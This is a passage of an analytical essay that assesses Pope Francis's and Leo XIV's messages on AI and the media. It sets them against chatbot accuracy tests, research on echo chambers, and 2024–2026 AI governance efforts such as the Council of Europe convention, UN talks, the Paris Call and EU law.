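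The broadcasters said they were looking for ways to continue the research, but the 2026 tests were run by others and covered different questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. The failures were more mundane, with chatbots giving outdated figures as current or stating a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In August, however, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation when it asked about fake content circulating online, in some cases after it had published a correction.

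The most direct test of what Francis feared is more encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They asked six chatbots about fifteen false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, using a neutral question and a leading one for each, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They let a falsehood go unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR let a search engine pass if a single relevant link on the first page avoided repeating it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links beneath them. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions in normal use, which is true, but those who do ask them are the people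 the propaganda has reached.

Chatbots did less well on the logistics of voting, a subject on which hardly anyone was trying to fool them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on an October 2026 test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of answers on this subject were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Claude's maker, Anthropic, said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test ran through its interface for developers, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. A voter given the wrong date by a chatbot could miss the election even if no one meant to deceive them.

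How much chatbots' errors matter depends on what voters would use instead. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a search engine, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He pointed out that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. If voters would otherwise skim a page of links, an assistant with a noticeable error rate may still leave them better informed. On this evidence, chatbots are a weaker channel for deliberate disinformation than Francis's account suggests, but they regularly make ordinary mistakes, which he did not discuss.

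### Echo chambers and the single answer

The evidence for echo chambers is weaker than Francis assumes. *Echo Chambers, Filter Bubbles, and Polarisation* (Ross Arguedas et al., 2022), a review of the research, reports estimates that only 6% to 8% of the British public live in partisan online news echo chambers. It also finds that search engines and social media generally lead people to slightly more varied news than they would choose for themselves.

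Facebook is closer to what Francis describes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) found that the typical American user got about half of what they saw there from like-minded people, pages and groups. But when the researchers cut that exposure by about a third for some 23,000 users around the 2020 election, the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment lasted three months, a short time to undo years of habit, and most research on this question covers rich democracies. Still, there is little support for the claim that echo chambers are the norm online.

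Francis makes a stronger point in one of his closing questions, when he asks how to prevent sources "from being reduced to one alone". This risk applies more to chatbots than to Facebook. A search engine returns ten links that may disagree, whereas an assistant usually returns one answer, and the user may never open the sources behind it. The EBU and BBC report that the *Financial Times* had lost 25% to 30% of the readers who used to arrive through search. They also cite BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

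A chatbot's single answer is not necessarily narrow. In NPR's test, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, and a digital literacy expert told NPR that a chatbot had once found him the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. But NPR also cites research in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. A government that controls most of what its citizens write can apparently influence the models trained on that writing. This is the kind of groupthink Francis had in mind, and users could not detect it by asking again in the same language.

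### Friends and oracles

Leo XIV's message for the 2026 Communications Day shifts the concern from the content machines produce to their resemblance to people. He writes that people scrolling through their feeds find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a bot. He says chatbots are good at covert persuasion because they adapt to each user. By being always available and "excessively 'affectionate'", they can also become "hidden architects of our emotional states". In his view, someone who replaces other people with such a system builds "a world of mirrors" and no longer meets anyone different from themselves.

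This develops the half of Francis's test about relationships with others, which the 2024 message mostly does not discuss. A chatbot companion might never state a falsehood or pretend to be human, and its user could still see less of friends who are less agreeable. Accuracy tests would not detect this harm. A lonely user might reply that they had nobody for the chatbot to replace, and in *Magnifica Humanitas* a few months later, Leo XIV concedes that imitated advice or empathy can be "genuinely helpful". But he warns there that people may gradually lose the desire for human company. Researchers could check this prediction over a period of years.

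Leo also covers what Francis's account of error left out. He warns against treating AI as an "oracle", and says that systems that present statistical probability as knowledge offer approximations of the truth that are sometimes "outright delusions". He then connects these errors with the decline of on-the-scene reporting, which leaves less to check them against.

### Journalism on the ground

Francis's answer to all these harms is reporting by people who go and see events for themselves. He maintains that only direct contact with the suffering of children, women and men shows how absurd wars are. Reporters were being killed in large numbers when he wrote. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group based in New York, counted 124 journalists and media workers killed in 2024, the most since its records began three decades earlier, and its count for 2025 was higher.

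However, Francis draws too sharp a contrast between witness and data. A reporter in one street can describe a bombed house but cannot see how many people died in the city, a statistic that victims' families have good reason to want. Analysts using satellite images have also established facts in places where no reporter could go. Witnesses can be mistaken, or see only what an army lets them see. A good account of a war needs both witnesses and data.

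The better argument for reporting on the ground is that chatbots depend on it. They could correct the false story about the monastery because someone had established who shelled it and published the result. NewsGuard had written a fact-check for all fifteen stories in the test. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. The chatbots' good results are therefore partly due to reporters, and might not last if reporters disappeared.

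Francis's condition for using AI in the media, that it support journalism on the ground and not eliminate it, is therefore sensible even for someone who cares only about accurate chatbots. It is easy to apply inside a newsroom. An editor can meet it by using AI to transcribe interviews so that a reporter has another afternoon in the field, but not by having AI assemble a war report from social media posts while the reporter stays home. But the condition addresses the wrong people if the newspaper loses income because of AI used outside the newsroom. When readers take the answer from an assistant and never visit the newspaper that paid for the reporting, the newspaper may dismiss its correspondent without having automated anything.

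In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV addresses this problem more directly by calling truth a common good that belongs to everyone, not to those with power or influence. He writes that AI did not start disinformation but is "a powerful amplifier" of it. He says that truthful information depends on trust and on people verifying facts, cross-checking sources and arguing responsibly, and that it does not come from centralised or automated control. He therefore asks public authorities for rules that make the selection of content more transparent, and wants stronger intermediary organisations, serious journalism and places for debate. If truth is a common good in this sense, it is no surprise that a market in quick answers pays for too few correspondents, since people can benefit from their reporting without paying for it.

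Leo XIV's best example is his own Church. He admits that Christian communities have not always been honest about the facts, and repeats Francis's thanks to journalists for reporting what goes wrong in the Church and giving a voice to victims of abuse. For years many bishops knew about the abuse and kept quiet. An AI assistant trained only on what dioceses chose to publish would have had no information about it.

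## Regulation, an international treaty and human responsibility

In the Communications Day message, Francis argues that algorithms are not neutral, so people must use "models of ethical regulation" to prevent harmful, discriminatory and unjust effects. He also wants to stop people from using AI to reduce pluralism, polarise opinion or create groupthink. He repeats his appeal for an international treaty, but adds that regulation "is, of itself, not sufficient".

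Francis moves too quickly from saying that algorithms are not neutral to calling for regulation. By his own account no human product is neutral, so this can't explain why algorithms in particular need a treaty. His Peace Day message gives better reasons. In it he warns that the criteria behind a decision may become obscure and that producers may escape responsibility for it. This is also why some rules have to apply in advance. An applicant rejected by a hiring program seldom learns why, and people cannot sue over a wrong they don't know about. Leo XIV similarly writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that exclusion can hide behind "a veneer of neutrality and objectivity". The argument supports testing systems before they are used to make decisions about people, but it is much weaker for programs that make no such decisions, such as one that writes poems.

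### Non-neutral tools and the inclination of the heart

Francis says that algorithms are not neutral. Shortly before that, he writes that everything within our reach becomes an opportunity or a threat "depending on the inclination of the heart", which, taken alone, sounds like the familiar view that tools are neutral and only their users are good or bad.

The two statements are compatible if the heart can be the designer's. Suppose a social network ranks posts by how long people look at them. A reporter with excellent intentions posts a careful account of the town budget, and the network ranks it below a quarrel. That ranking reflects priorities built into the system before the reporter used it. Leo XIV develops this idea in paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he says that every technical tool embodies choices through what it "measures, ignores and optimizes". If a system is built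 to treat some lives as less worthy, he says, using it well is not enough, and people must also examine its design and data.

But some harms occur without anyone having bad intentions. A company might train a hiring program on ten years of its own decisions, hoping to be fairer, and get one that prefers people like those it already employs. Francis recognised this possibility in the Peace Day message, where he wrote that algorithms can reproduce the prejudices around them. Everyone involved may have had a good heart, yet the program is still a threat to the applicants. Both statements can hold only if "everything" is an exaggeration. A company with a good heart will want to fix the program once it knows about the fault, but it has to test the program to discover the fault.

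### What the treaty would have to settle

In section 8 of the Peace Day message, Francis asks the community of nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" regulating AI's development and use "in its many forms". He expects states to regulate AI at home, and international organisations to help them reach agreements and coordinate enforcement. The rules should prevent harmful practices and encourage good ones, by stimulating new approaches. He wants the debate to include the poor, the powerless and others whom global decision-makers often ignore.

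Neither message specifies which systems the treaty would cover, who would enforce it or how one country could check that another was complying. The phrase "in its many forms" could include both a spam filter and a missile. Verification is probably the hardest part, because a trained model is a file that people can copy, although the data centres used to train the largest models are difficult to hide. A pope can reasonably leave drafting to diplomats, but a broad treaty would be harder to enforce, since it is likely to be vague and governments are unlikely to accept inspections except on a narrow subject. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI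 to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The closest thing to the treaty Francis requested is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it four months after the Communications Day message. Countries that join must protect human dignity, privacy, equality and people's ability to form opinions freely. They must ensure accountability for harm, give people a way to complain, and have measures for identifying AI-generated content. They must also consider whether to ban uses of AI they find incompatible with human rights.

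These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the organisation's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted this unequal treatment. The convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover the autonomous weapons that worried Francis in December 2023. It also lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, and it mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use.

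The convention leaves enforcement to each country, which sets up an independent oversight body and reports to the other members within two years. It provides for no international inspectors or fines, and countries settle disputes by negotiation.

It is also not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then at least three months must pass before it takes effect. Because it had only one ratification by October 2026, it cannot take effect before 2027.

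The Holy See took part in the negotiations as an observer state, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*, and the convention is open to non-member states that helped draft it. Yet the Holy See has not signed it. It may want a treaty with wider membership, or one that covers weapons. But it has joined treaties before to set an example. In 2017 it signed and ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the day the treaty opened for signature, though it has none. Its decision not to sign the only binding international treaty on AI is hard to reconcile with two papal appeals for one.

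### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The UN has so far produced discussion and shared evidence. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel warned there that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that this was the first discussion of AI anywhere for 111 of the participating countries. This partly meets Francis's wish that the less powerful be heard.

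In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not join them.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements among the proposed contents. This is more detailed than Francis's appeal, but a framework need not be a treaty. The next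 day Guterres did ask the Security Council for a legally binding instrument, though on lethal autonomous weapons, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the one-year deadline.

Two weeks before the summit, France had gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on AI safety. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, later counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The original list does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. The companies promise to disclose known risks, to build ways of shutting their models down, and to support independent evaluation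 "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording leaves a company free to decide that an evaluation isn't appropriate. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

### How far the law answers the eleven questions

The EU has done more than the treaty-makers to answer the eleven questions Francis asked, mainly through three laws. The Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act limits the power of the largest platforms. The EU adopted both in 2022, before Francis wrote his message. The AI Act followed in 2024 and takes effect in stages.

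Francis's first question is about the dignity of media workers and users. The AI Act classes systems that recruit, assess or monitor employees as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. They do not stop a publisher from replacing a sub-editor with a program. Users already have more protection, since the Digital Services Act lets them learn why a platform removed a post and challenge the decision.

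The Digital Markets Act's interoperability rule requires the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller rivals that request it. WhatsApp began doing so with two small European apps in late 2025. The rule does not cover social networks, so someone who leaves Facebook still loses their contacts there.

Francis also asks how platforms can accept responsibility for content and advertising "in the same way as editors". EU law mostly does not require this. A newspaper can be liable for a letter as soon as it prints it, but a platform is generally liable for a user's illegal post only if it knows about the post and fails to act. This limit is reasonable, because a platform liable for every post would delete anything doubtful. But a platform that decides which posts millions of people see is doing part of an editor's job, and the Digital Services Act partly reflects this by requiring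 the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The exemption for users' posts also fits chatbots badly, because the owner's program writes the answers.

Two questions in the message concern the transparency of ranking and of information processing. Platforms must describe the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms and search engines must offer a version that doesn't rely on a user profile. A description such as "your activity and the popularity of the post" may satisfy a curious user, but it is less useful to a newspaper whose traffic has halved. Approved researchers can request internal data from the largest services, and this data is more likely to show whether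 a service is making a person or an opinion hard to find.

The AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. Neither rule would reveal who is behind an anonymous account. In this message, Francis treats anonymity only as a shield for people with something to hide. But he also thanked journalists for hearing the voices of abuse victims, some of whom could speak only because nobody printed their names.

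The AI Act answers his question about simulated images most directly. Companies that make image generators must add marks that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them, with lighter requirements for obvious art and satire. These duties were generally due to apply from August 2026, though the EU has moved to give generators already on the market a few more months to add the marks. Under these rules, Midjourney would have to mark the picture of Francis in a puffer jacket. But the Act exempts people acting privately from the duty to disclose, so neither a hobbyist who made the picture as a joke nor the friends who reposted it would have had to say it was fake. The experiments with the fake confessions also showed that labels do not fully undo belief.

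The law is much less help with the two questions about plurality of sources. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires countries to assess whether media mergers threaten pluralism, but it does not require a chatbot to consult more than one newspaper. Lawmakers could try to require this, but having a government choose the sources would be worse than the problem Francis describes.

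On energy, EU rules rely on disclosure rather than limits. Operators of larger data centres report their consumption, and developers of general-purpose models must document how much energy their models use, usually for regulators rather than the public. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV also raises water use and asks for more sustainable technology, but he gives no target either.

Francis's last question, about access for developing countries, has no strong legal answer. The Council of Europe's convention only encourages its members to help other countries comply with it. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills and capacity, and participants in the Barbados summit suggested regional pools of computing power, but both depend on donors. Leo XIV's principle is far more demanding. He counts algorithms, patents and data among the goods intended for everyone, and says that owners who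 don't share them adequately violate that principle. If governments acted on this, they would have to require companies to share some of what they own.

### Who has to answer for the harm

The "we" in the Communications Day message includes states, companies, communicators and every user, because Francis wants all people to be "discerning participants" in communication.

A critic can object that a duty shared by everyone leaves a victim with nobody to sue. If a chatbot falsely accuses a teacher of a crime, the teacher can't learn from an appeal to conscience whether to pursue the developer, the website that installed the chatbot or the parent who spread the story. Worse, a company can agree with the whole appeal without changing its practices.

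Leo XIV answers much of this objection in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wants responsibility "clearly defined at every stage", from designers to the people who rely on a system for concrete decisions. By accountability he means being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and repair the damage. He says that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and asks for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who don't give up their own role. He is also willing to slow the adoption of AI. He does not want to leave the matter to the companies' own efforts at alignment, the word with which Francis ended his Italian text, and argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality.

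This is an improvement, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability. According to allAfrica, someone at the Barbados summit asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country, and she said yes. Leo's principle implies that somebody should pay, but a customer may have given the agent its instructions and another firm may have removed its safeguards. EU law settles part of the problem. Its new liability rules treat software sold from 9 December 2026 as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a ruined reputation, so they would not help the teacher. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

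Leo also agrees with Francis that regulation is not enough, but for a different reason. Francis follows the remark with a call to grow in humanity. Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from commercial and military races and from monopolies, and opened to public debate. His addition to regulation is largely political, and people can check whether it has happened. The two approaches are compatible, because laws depend on people willing to use them. An engineer who finds that a company has hidden a dangerous test result needs a conscience to report it and legal protection to keep their job afterwards. In the Government.nl text of the Paris Call, governments promise confidential channels for such people.

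The Vatican has also made rules for itself. Since January 2025 Vatican City State, the territory the pope governs, has banned AI uses that discriminate against or manipulate people, required labels on AI-generated material, and reserved the interpretation of law to human judges. A five-member commission monitors the rules. In 2026 Leo XIV set up another commission to coordinate work on AI among departments of the Holy See. Both bodies can give the Vatican practical experience of the problems it writes about, but neither is the independent oversight that Leo asks of others, because they belong to the administration whose use of AI they deal with. If the Holy See joined the Council of Europe's convention, Article 26 would require it to have an oversight body that acts independently and impartially.
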